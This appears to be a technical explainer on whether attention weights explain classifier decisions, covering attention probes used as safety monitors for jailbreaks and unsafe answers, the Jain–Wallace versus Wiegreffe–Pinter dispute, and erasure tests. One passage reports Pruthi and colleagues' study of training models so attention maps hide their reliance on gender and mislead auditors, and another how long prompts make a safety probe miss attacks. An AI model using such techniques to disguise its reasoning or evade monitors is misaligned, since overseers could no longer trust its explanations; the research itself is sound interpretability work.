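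On validation data, the network scored 25.84 without added context, 26.20 with context in the queries alone, 26.36 with it in the keys alone and 26.42 with it in both. Yang, Li and colleagues concluded that keys benefit more than queries from global information. They suggest that a key needs to reflect the other items because the softmax makes keys compete. But the difference between keys and queries is only 0.16 points, and they don't report how much it varies between training runs. Their analyses also used the combined context by default, not the global context alone.

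Another reason for caution is that global context in the keys can favour one item over another only because the gate μ differs between items. The context vector is the same for every item, so if μ were also the same for every key, the context would add the same number to all the scores in a row. The softmax would cancel that number, just as it cancels the key bias in the experiments of Namazifar and colleagues. The only remaining effect would be that the factor 1 − μ makes the weights more equal. This restriction does not apply to global context in the queries or to the query bias.

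The average gates for global context were high in the lower layers and fell towards the top, while those for deep context stayed near 0.5 throughout. Yang, Li and colleagues explain that one layer can capture little of a sentence's overall meaning, but more builds up as each layer mixes the items again. They also found larger gates for function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than for nouns and verbs. But a gate is only a mixing proportion, so a gate of 0.6 may hardly change the attention weights if the context vector is small or points in a direction that no query matches.

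### Choosing a layer and a head

Suppose a transformer with four layers and eight heads per layer processes ten conversation turns, each as one vector. It produces 32 attention matrices with 100 weights each. A developer may want to colour the turns, for example to show why a detector flagged the conversation as a jailbreak (an attempt to get a language model to break its safety rules). This requires one number per turn, which the network doesn't compute, so the developer has to choose a layer, a head and a row, or decide how to average them.

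Averaging the heads' weights can produce a pattern that no head has. If one head gives three turns the weights 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, the average is 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275. The middle turn is now the darkest, although neither head gave it the highest weight. Heads also differ in their influence on the output, because each has its own value vectors and a further trained matrix combines their outputs. An average hides these differences, just as the summed map of Lin and colleagues hid differences in influence between its rows.

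Averaging the rows causes another problem in language models that generate text from left to right, where a mask prevents each item from attending to later items. With three items and equal scores, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The column averages are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so the first item looks most important even though every score is the same.

Choosing a single head is also risky, because its map may look sensible by chance. Suppose the 32 heads are unrelated to the label, and each head's highest weight in the displayed row falls randomly and independently on one of the ten turns. The chance that at least one head gives its highest weight to the turn the developer expected is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Real heads are neither random nor independent, but a developer who searches many maps for a sensible one will often find it, whether or not that head affected the decision.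 The developer can avoid this by fixing the rule for choosing a map before looking at any.

Most language models compute weights for tokens, which are words or parts of words, not whole turns, so a map of turns also requires choosing how to combine the token weights in each turn. Suppose a turn of 200 tokens has a weight of 0.003 on each token and a turn of 10 tokens has 0.04 on each. Adding the weights gives the long turn 0.6 and the short one 0.4, so the long turn is darker on the map. Averaging them makes the short turn more than ten times as dark as the long one.

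### Attention probes

Since 2025, researchers have also used attention pooling to classify text with probes, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes as small classifiers trained on the frozen internal activations of a larger model. An attention probe assigns one learned weight to each token instead of one to each pair of tokens. The probe therefore doesn't need a square matrix of weights, though the underlying large language model still uses one.

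McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a probe with one head. It had to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. If the matrix A has one row per token, the probe's output before it becomes a probability is

f(A) = softmax(A θ_q)ᵀ A θ_v

This is HAN's attention pooling without the tanh, with the trained vector θ_q replacing u and θ_v replacing the class vector. Each token again contributes its weight times a second number, which a map of the weights doesn't show.

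Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the version with several heads. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts that users send to Google's Gemini models. A small neural network first transforms each token's vector xⱼ separately into yⱼ, and the heads then produce

f = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ), with αₕⱼ = exp(qₕ · yⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qₕ · yₘ)

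Each head h has its own trained vectors qₕ and vₕ, which are the same for all prompts, whereas a transformer computes its queries from the text. The heads' outputs are added directly, so token j contributes exactly Σₕ αₕⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

Learned weights do not always improve a probe much. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens. Attention did best on their development data, but its lead over simple averaging was small. On the test data, it did slightly worse than a variant that uses a single trained vector for both the attention scores and the values. They suggest that the whole conversation often determines whether the stakes are high, which favours methods that include every token.

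EleutherAI, a research group, tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. Probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging, while those with one head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two improved accuracy about as much as going from two to eight. On a second collection of datasets, where using only the last token worked better than averaging, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes.

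EleutherAI also measured the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all tokens have equal weight. Entropy generally rose with the number of heads, though it also varied a lot between datasets. The more accurate probes therefore tended to have more diffuse maps. The probe also adds a trained multiple of each token's position to its score, so a dark patch near the start or end of a text may have little to do with the words there.

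EleutherAI's published example texts came from single-head probes. In a set of short biographies, the probe gave high weights to words related to gender. The dataset records both gender and occupation, and EleutherAI does not specify which one the probe predicted. High weights on these words would be unsurprising if the probe predicted gender, but could reveal a biased shortcut if it predicted occupation. Either way, the weights are only a first clue, because EleutherAI did not remove the words and check whether the predictions changed.

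EleutherAI started training with all the scoring parameters at zero, so the attention weights start out equal, apart from any effect of position. *ReLope* (2026) also starts with nearly equal weights in its attention probe, which predicts whether a model that handles images and text will answer correctly. Unequal weights in such a probe therefore come from training, but they don't always work better than equal ones.

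In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (October 2026) trained probes to detect unsafe answers, which were much rarer than safe ones. When they described each token by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, attention pooling, which learns how to weight the tokens, consistently did worse than averaging on these unbalanced classes. Giving the rare class more influence in training helped substantially, but attention still lagged behind overall. Bakker and Louizos suggest that a rare class gives the probe too little evidence about which tokens to favour. With ordinary internal vectors, attention and averaging performed about equally well. Still, an attention map from the weaker probe would show a weighting that made classification worse, even if the words it highlighted looked relevant.

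Probes also require a choice of layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B based on its accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a probe on parts of the training data held out from its training. This is a better way to choose than judging by how an attention map looks. But the best layer for classification may not be the one the language model relies on when it writes an answer.

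The random starting point of training also affects the attention weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains three versions of each attention probe from different random starting points and averages their scores. Each text therefore has three sets of attention weights, and the average score does not determine which set a heat map should show.

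In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) summarised the tokens within each layer of a frozen Llama model and then combined the layer summaries, so they didn't have to choose a layer by hand. They used the same method for both steps. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxic content, fixed pooling reached an F1 score of 73.5. A gate that scored each token separately reached 80.5, and self-attention, in which tokens attend to one another again before pooling, reached 84.5. On film reviews, the gate and self-attention had almost the same accuracy, 95.05% and 95.15%. Self-attention also had about 350 times as many trained parameters as the gate, so its advantage on ToxicChat may not come only from letting tokens attend to one another.

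Meyoyan and Del Corro's gate applies the tanh last, so every score lies between −1 and 1, and no weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another. In a text of 100 tokens, the highest possible weight is about 0.07. A pale, even map from this gate may therefore be a result of the formula.

### Where the context enters

Even if a segment's neighbours change neither its score nor its vector, they affect its weight through the softmax total, and this effect can be large in a long text. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 points higher than all the other tokens in the prompt. Together they receive 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in one of 900,000 tokens.

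Kramár and colleagues found a failure of this kind in an attention probe trained on short prompts, which missed 87.9% of the attacks in very long prompts and raised no false alarms on long harmless ones. The probe therefore raised too few alarms on long inputs, although the paper describes the softmax as causing too many. After training on long prompts, the probe missed 1.3% of the attacks, with 1.2% false alarms. They also designed a probe that can be trained on short prompts alone, which takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of the attacks, with 1.2% false alarms. Extra length can therefore make a probe miss a passage, but training on long prompts or pooling within windows can largely prevent this.

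The designs differ in what happens to a segment when one of its neighbours changes:

| Where context enters | Examples | Effect of changing one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Only the softmax total | pooling of segments that the encoder processed separately | the weights of all other segments rise or fall by the same factor |
| The score | word weights in CAHAN and in Raheja and Tetreault's model | weights can change relative to one another, while the vectors they multiply stay the same |
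| The vector | the model of Liu and colleagues, self-attention, and the language model beneath an attention probe | the segment's new vector changes, and so can any weights that a later step computes from it |

Many networks belong in more than one row of the table. For example, Yang, Li and colleagues added context to the attention scores of a transformer whose layers already mix the vectors. Every design in the table also normalizes its scores with a softmax.

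A developer can check whether neighbours affect a pooling map only through the softmax total by replacing one segment and comparing the weights of two others before and after. If only the total has changed, the ratio of those two weights stays at exp(eᵢ − eⱼ), whatever the new segment contains. If the ratio changes, the replaced segment has affected the scores of the other two, either directly or through their vectors. When neighbours affect only the total, a developer can compare weights within one text, but a weight of 0.2 does not mean the same thing in a short conversation as in a long one.

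## Different weights, same decision

If very different attention weights would have produced the same decision, it is hard to see how the actual weights could explain it. People who read a heat map as the reason for a label usually assume that a different map would have come with a different label. The argument against reading maps this way started a dispute in 2019 that researchers still cite.

Suppose a classifier with two labels pools three segments. A segment's logit is what the classifier would compute if that segment had all the weight, and the three logits are 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. Since the weights add up to 1, the logit for the whole text is the weighted average of these numbers, and the probability of the first label is 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)).

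| Weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.07 | 0.888 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.00 | 0.881 |

The first two maps are darkest at opposite ends of the text, but their probabilities differ by only 0.007. In the last row, the first segment has zero weight, yet the probability is the same as in the top row. Any set of weights would give a probability between 0.870 and 0.891.

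This depends on the segments' own logits, which the heat map doesn't show. If the logits were 2.5, 0 and 0, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would again give a probability of 0.881, but (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) would give 0.562. The map for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) looks the same in both cases, although moving the weight changes the probability greatly only in the second.

### Weights and other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined whether attention weights in trained networks faithfully explain predictions. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

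Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, followed by one attention layer and an output layer. It weighted words rather than longer segments but used the same pooling formula. For comparison, they also used an encoder that processes each word separately, with learned attention weights on top. Additive scores, which use a tanh, and dot-product scores gave broadly similar results.

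Seven of the tasks were binary classification. The texts were film reviews, single sentences from film reviews, tweets that might mention a drug's side effects, posts about baseball or hockey, news about business or world affairs, and hospital discharge summaries. The summaries were used for two tasks, recognising diabetes and telling acute from chronic anaemia. Jain and Wallace added question answering and a task in which the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

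They compared the weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted and the model runs again. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how the weights and the importance scores order each pair of words. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order and 0 if equally many pairs are in the same and opposite orders. Without ties, 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

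The table gives the mean τ for texts with each of the two labels.

| Task | Average words | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, separate words | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentences | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Film reviews | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
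| Baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| World or business | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anaemia (acute / chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

For the recurrent encoder, agreement was modest at best and almost absent for the sports posts. The mean τ with the gradient ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 in question answering and from 0.36 to 0.42 in the sentence-pair task. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent states cause the weak agreement, because each one can contain information from the whole text.

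Attention weights agreed with gradients much more when the encoder processed words separately. This is partly built into the comparison, because when a word can affect the output only through its own vector, its attention weight is a factor in its gradient. But the same property also makes the weight a better guide to the word's influence in such a model.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the two importance measures are not a ground truth, and that τ counts every pair of words, so hundreds of irrelevant words can hide agreement about the few that matter. But they point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention, even though the irrelevant words should have added the same noise to that comparison.

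### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test whether different weights would change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. They left the word states unchanged and recorded the median change in the output. They measured this change by total variation distance, which with two labels is the difference in the probability of either label. For the first two rows of the three-segment example, this distance is 0.007.

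Shuffling the attention weights hardly changed many predictions, even in some texts where a single word had a high weight. One review calls a film a "waste of time". The network gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stood out on the attention map. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

Confident predictions look especially stable when changes are measured in probabilities, because a large change in the logit can barely change the probability. For example, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6, and doubling this logit to −9.2 would lower the probability by less than 0.01.

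Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights α and β by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σᵢ αᵢ ln(αᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ βᵢ ln(βᵢ / mᵢ), with mᵢ = (αᵢ + βᵢ) / 2

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. The divergence between the first two rows of the three-segment example is 0.31. The weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) have the maximum divergence, although both give exactly the same probability.

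For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the original ones by nearly the maximum possible amount. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original weights favored one word. In the negative film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the probability at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so explaining it by the highlighted word is misleading.

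The attention weights mattered more on the diabetes task. When the network detected diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only weights close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are very reliable signs of the disease. This would resemble the example with own logits of 2.5, 0 and 0. In records without diabetes, the search again found very different weights.

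The diabetes results also show that τ is a poor indicator of how the most important words affect the prediction. The weights mattered more to the prediction in records with diabetes than in those without, yet the mean τ was lower (0.38 versus 0.47).

### Weights that a trained model produces

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights for each text individually. For an average film review, the weights combine 179 numbers into one, so another combination can unsurprisingly give the same result. The search did not show that any trained model would produce such weights.

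Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on recurrent networks, using six of the seven classification tasks. They first trained networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews. On the other three tasks, it fell by less than 0.01. In 2016, Yang and colleagues had found similarly small gains from using attention instead of averaging. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two tasks with news and sports texts couldn't help settle the dispute, because a network that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They kept the review sentences as a borderline case.

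This test, like the comparison by Yang and colleagues, doesn't show whether a network that learned unequal weights relies on them, because the network with equal weights could adapt its other parameters.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting points, to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were fairly stable for review sentences but varied a lot for records without diabetes. This makes it less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found weights far from the original ones for those records.

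The next test transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights indicate which words matter, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores with each set of weights. The adversarial weights in the last row come from networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights.

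| Weights in the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights worked better than those the simpler network learned on its own, though the margin was tiny for review sentences. Adversarial weights were usually much worse, except on the anaemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words dominate those records, so the adversarial weights had stayed closer to the original ones.

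The original weights are therefore not arbitrary, but their usefulness in another network does not show that they faithfully explain the first network's decision. The recurrent network read the whole text before computing the weights, so they may also give the simpler network information about context that it could not have obtained itself.

The adversarial networks were the most direct reply to Jain and Wallace, because one set of parameters had to produce the alternative weights for every text. On all four remaining tasks, their weights diverged from the original ones by more than 0.4 on average, with nearly the same F1 scores as ordinary networks. At larger divergences, the F1 score for film reviews was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615, but for diabetes it was 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, which is worse than with equal weights. For the same change in the predictions, the search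 on individual texts had found much larger divergences than the adversarial networks did. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore think the search made weights seem much easier to change than they are, but they confirm that weights often can change.

An adversarial network also has its own word vectors, so its map and the original network's map may each be right about their own network. The adversarial network shows that good predictions do not guarantee one particular map. Jain and Wallace's search kept the vectors fixed, so it shows that a single network's output layer would have given nearly the same answer with other attention weights.

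Two of Jain and Wallace's findings still hold after the exchange. In recurrent networks, attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores over all the words of a text. And for many texts, very different weights on the same vectors lead to nearly the same prediction. Their conclusion that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations is too broad. It doesn't fit the records with diabetes, it is much less convincing for encoders that process words separately, and some of the evidence comes from tasks where attention was hardly needed.

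### More than one sufficient segment

The claim that only one of the two words can be responsible is also doubtful. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention weights provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a decision can have several. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights are a real problem if the explanation has to describe faithfully how inputs lead to outputs.

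A text can contain more evidence than the decision needs. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, give the example of a film review with several favourable passages, any of which would be enough for a positive label. Different weights then highlight different pieces of good evidence. Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility and argued that the map should highlight all of them. A softmax makes that difficult because the weights must sum to 1, so giving more to one passage leaves less for the others. If two passages are equally good evidence but their scores differ by 2.2, their weights are about 0.9 and 0.1, and a reader will probably overlook the second one.

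A recent classifier that attends to whole sentences suggests that such surplus evidence can be common. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) predicted which laws apply to a court case. Their encoder turns each sentence of the case into a separate vector, and each law has its own attention weights over the sentences. They treated the sentences with the highest weights as the explanation, then ran the classifier on these sentences alone and on the case without them.

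On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the highlighted sentences alone led to the same law as the full text in 90.2% of predictions, but removing them changed only 12.2% of predictions. So in at least 78% of predictions, the highlighted sentences and the remaining ones each led to the same law on their own. For Indian criminal cases, the highlighted sentences alone were enough in 70.9% of predictions and removing them changed 43.0%, so each set was enough on its own in at least 27.9%. Pawar and colleagues side with Wiegreffe and Pinter and conclude that the weights provide useful explanations. Their results support the claim that the highlighted sentences are often enough, but not that they are the only reason for the prediction. Without the same test on randomly chosen sentences, it is also unclear how much of the 90.2% is due to the weights, since many other sentences might have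 been enough.

### Different weights with exactly the same output

In the experiments so far, different attention weights led to nearly the same probability. In a transformer's self-attention, different weights can also produce exactly the same vectors, so later layers receive the same input. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves this for texts whose token count exceeds the number of entries in a head's value vectors by at least two.

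The proof works by counting equations. For one row of the attention matrix, each entry of the head's output sets one condition on the weights, and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 sets another. In BERT, a widely used transformer encoder, the value vectors have 64 entries. A text of 128 tokens therefore has 128 weights per row but only 65 conditions, which leaves at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Because softmax makes every weight positive, small enough changes in these directions keep them all positive.

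The proof doesn't show that the alternative weights differ much from the original ones, since weights close to zero leave little room for change. It also doesn't show that the head could compute them from its queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds this second requirement to its definition, so weights count as unidentifiable only if the head could compute the alternative. This requirement is the formal counterpart of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model produces.

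Naim and Asher tried to make the weights unique again by removing the part that has no effect on the output. In effect, their method chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that add up to 1 and give the same output. Applied to the segments' own logits in the three-segment example, it turns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into equal weights of one third. The first segment is no longer darker than the others, because equal weights give the same output.

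Naim and Asher also state that their method never produces negative weights, but in the same example it turns (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) into approximately (0.33, −0.02, 0.68). They applied the method to original weights and to adversarial weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure, and report that the results were nearly the same where the predictions were. They also found that the reduced weights were rather uniform. If so, the part that two competing maps share may have much less contrast than either map, and a developer who displays the original weights is showing contrasts that had no effect on the output.

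### What an auditor can learn from the map

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their adversarial networks as an experiment, but a developer could also have a motive for changing the attention map. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that training can lower the attention weight on chosen words while the model continues to use them, usually with little loss of accuracy.

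In one task, pronouns in short biographies determined the label, so a model had to use them to classify every biography correctly. A recurrent network reached 63.3% accuracy when the pronouns were hidden. When they were visible, it reached 100% and put 96.8% of its attention weight on gender words. After the altered training, it put practically no weight on these words but still reached 100% accuracy. Information about the gender words can reach the output through the vectors of neighbouring words, or a larger vector can compensate for a smaller weight.

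In a second task, models had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using data in which gender was a strong clue to occupation. A recurrent network's attention weight on gender words fell from 50.3% to less than 0.1%, while its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The method was less successful when models had to judge film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached while putting little weight on the review itself. The recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT, a larger model, stayed at about 90%.

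Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students maps from the occupation task. With the original weights, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the altered weights, they thought it had influenced none, although the model still relied on gender. The altered maps did not look suspicious to the students, who rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the original maps. Three people are too few to estimate how often such maps would mislead others.

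An auditor who sees only a heat map therefore cannot use a low weight on "she" as evidence that the model ignores gender. Confirming that the map shows the weights the model computed would not help. The auditor needs to change the inputs, for example by replacing "Ms." and "she" with "Mr." and "he", and compare the model's predictions. It would also help to know how the developer trained the model. Pruthi and colleagues point out that even if ordinary attention weights are informative, relying on them requires knowing the training objective.

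They also criticise Jain and Wallace's search because it finds weights that the model does not actually produce, so nobody would be shown them. Their own altered weights are more worrying for an auditor, because those would appear in a report.

### Whether the model used these weights

The dispute involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model used the displayed weights in this run, and whether other weights would have led to the same decision. For attention pooling, the formula shows that the model used the displayed weights, whether or not others would have led to the same decision. In the three-segment example with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the first segment supplied 1.6 of the total logit of 2.0, even though the other two could have produced the same logit without it. But most readers want to know whether the weights made a difference, and the only way to find out is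 to change them.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support. Work from 2026 has instead examined particular models and outputs. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When their intermediate visual-reasoning steps were removed, the models lost some correct answers. Changing only how attention was distributed over the image, while keeping its total weight on the image constant, recovered some of these answers, which shows that attention affected the output. But even an idealised distribution recovered only 49–60% of the lost answers, so attention did not fully explain the loss.

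*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) describes a model that forecast when demand would peak. Its forecasts were close to the observed times, but its attention weights peaked much further off. The weights were not random, since they were consistent across test periods. They also responded to the input, becoming nearly equal when the researchers removed variation in the weather data. The paper concludes that what an attention mechanism does and whether its weights explain a particular output should be tested separately.

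An intervention must also change the weights enough to be a fair test. Otherwise, an unchanged output could just mean that the weights barely moved. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly used encoder models for classification, and it extends the question to language models that generate text. It checks that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention weight before testing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

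For a classifier with two labels and a single pooling step, a developer can determine whether other attention weights could change the label by computing each segment's own logit from the existing vectors, without any search. If these logits are all positive or all negative, no attention weights on those vectors can change the label. If the signs differ, some weights would reverse it, and the developer can check how far the actual weights are from doing so. In the three-segment example, all the segments' own logits are positive, so the weights could not have affected the label.

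## Removing the segments with the highest weights

An erasure test removes part of the input or of a layer and measures how the output changes. At an attention pooling layer, a researcher can set one segment's weight to zero, rescale the other weights so they add up to 1, and rerun only the layers after the pooling. The other segment vectors don't change, so they keep any information that the encoder passed to them from the removed segment. A more thorough test deletes the segment's text and reruns the whole network, which removes this information too.

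Deleting a segment's text and setting its attention weight to zero give the same result if the encoder processes every segment separately. Deletion then leaves the other vectors unchanged, and the softmax rescales their weights just as the researcher would after zeroing one. If the segments exchange information before the pooling, the results can differ widely. Zeroing a segment's weight may have no effect even though the segment shaped the decision through its neighbours' vectors.

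### The effect of zeroing one weight

For a classifier with two labels and a single linear pooling layer, a short calculation gives the effect of zeroing a weight. Suppose that a segment has weight a and own logit s, and that the whole text has the logit L. Since L is the weighted average of the segments' own logits, the other segments together contribute L − as, and their weights add up to 1 − a. Rescaling these weights gives the new logit

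L′ = (L − as) / (1 − a)

so the logit falls by

L − L′ = a(s − L) / (1 − a)

If the segment's own logit is lower than the text's, this number is negative and removing the segment raises the logit. That can happen even when the segment supports the label, because the remaining segments may support it more strongly.

In the example where the segments' own logits are 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 and their weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the text's logit is 2.0. Removing the segment with weight 0.8 doesn't change the text's logit, because the segment's own logit s equals the text's logit L. Removing either of the other two moves the text's logit by 0.011, so the darkest segment on the heat map has the smallest effect.

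A result of zero means that the remaining segments would have produced the same logit on their own, but the network may still have used the removed segment. If the segments' own logits are instead 2.5, 0 and 0, the same weights still give a logit of 2.0, but removing the segment with weight 0.8 lowers the logit to 0 and the probability from 0.881 to 0.5. The heat maps for the two cases are identical, so only the erasure test distinguishes them.

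If m is the logit of the text without the segment, the drop also equals a(s − m), so a high weight has a large effect only if s and m differ greatly. Removing the segment changes the label only if m and L have opposite signs. With more than two labels, the formula applies to the difference between any two labels' logits, and the label changes only if the remaining segments favour another label.

Without rescaling, the test would give a very different result. In the example with own logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and with no constant in the classifier, zeroing the weight of 0.8 would lower the logit from 2.0 to 0.4. Most of that drop would come from the shrinking of the pooled vector, because the remaining weights add up to only 0.2. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescaled the weights for this reason. Vectors this small never occur in training, so the network's response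 to them might not represent its normal behaviour.

### How much Serrano and Smith had to remove

Serrano and Smith ran these tests on 24 classifiers. Their data were Yahoo questions on ten topics, film reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. For each dataset, they trained networks like HAN and flat networks with one attention layer over all the words. They tested the HAN-like networks by removing sentences and the flat networks by removing words. They trained each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that mixes a word only with its close neighbours, and with no encoder.

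They first removed either the item with the highest weight or a random other item. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost equal. The table shows how often the predicted label changed in HAN with its recurrent encoders.

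| Dataset | Average sentences | Neither removal changed the label | Only removing the top sentence did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 6.2 | 89.6% | 8.7% |
| Film reviews | 16.2 | 84.2% | 12.2% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 87.1% | 7.6% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 87.7% | 8.9% |

In the remaining texts, at most about 5%, removing the random sentence changed the label. Removing the top sentence therefore changed the label more often than removing a random one, but in the great majority of texts the label stayed the same without the top sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any one of which may be enough. HAN's final layer is linear, so the formula applies here, and an unchanged label means that the remaining sentences still gave it the highest score. Removing a different sentence, or several at once, might have changed the label.

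Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the label changed. The fewer removals a ranking needs, the better it identifies the items that the decision depends on. They ranked the items in four ways: by attention weight, at random, by gradient, and by the product of gradient and weight. Their gradient measures how the predicted label's probability responds to a small change in an attention weight, whereas Jain and Wallace's measured the response to a change in a word's input. With a linear final layer, Serrano and Smith's gradient ranks items by how strongly their vectors support the predicted label over the alternatives, which a heat map of the weights does not show.

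Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the label sooner than removing them at random, but later than ranking them by gradient or by the product of gradient and attention weight. In 10 of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

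The gradient alone was less successful at picking a single item. In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the item with the largest gradient changed the label less often than removing the item with the highest weight. Removing the item with the largest product of gradient and weight changed the label more often than removing the highest-weight item in all 24. This fits the formula a(s − m), in which an item needs both a high weight and strong support for the label to have a large effect.

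All the rankings needed many removals to change the label. In several classifiers, the median text had to lose all or nearly all of its items. The true figures would be worse, because Serrano and Smith left out texts whose label stayed the same even after they removed every item and replaced the pooled vector with zeros. Flat networks often weight hundreds of words, so even a perfect ranking could produce an explanation too long to use.

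The number of removals needed to change a label depended heavily on the encoder. In flat networks, it was far lower with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and much lower still without an encoder. Attention then ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many vectors, so removing the original word's vector leaves most of the evidence in place. This fits Jain and Wallace's earlier finding that attention correlated much more strongly with gradients when the encoder processed words separately. But dropping the recurrent encoder altogether, which made the weights more informative, also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

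### Deleting the highlighted text

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for tests that delete text. Both start from the probability p that the classifier gives to its predicted label. If x is the full text and r is the highlighted part, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

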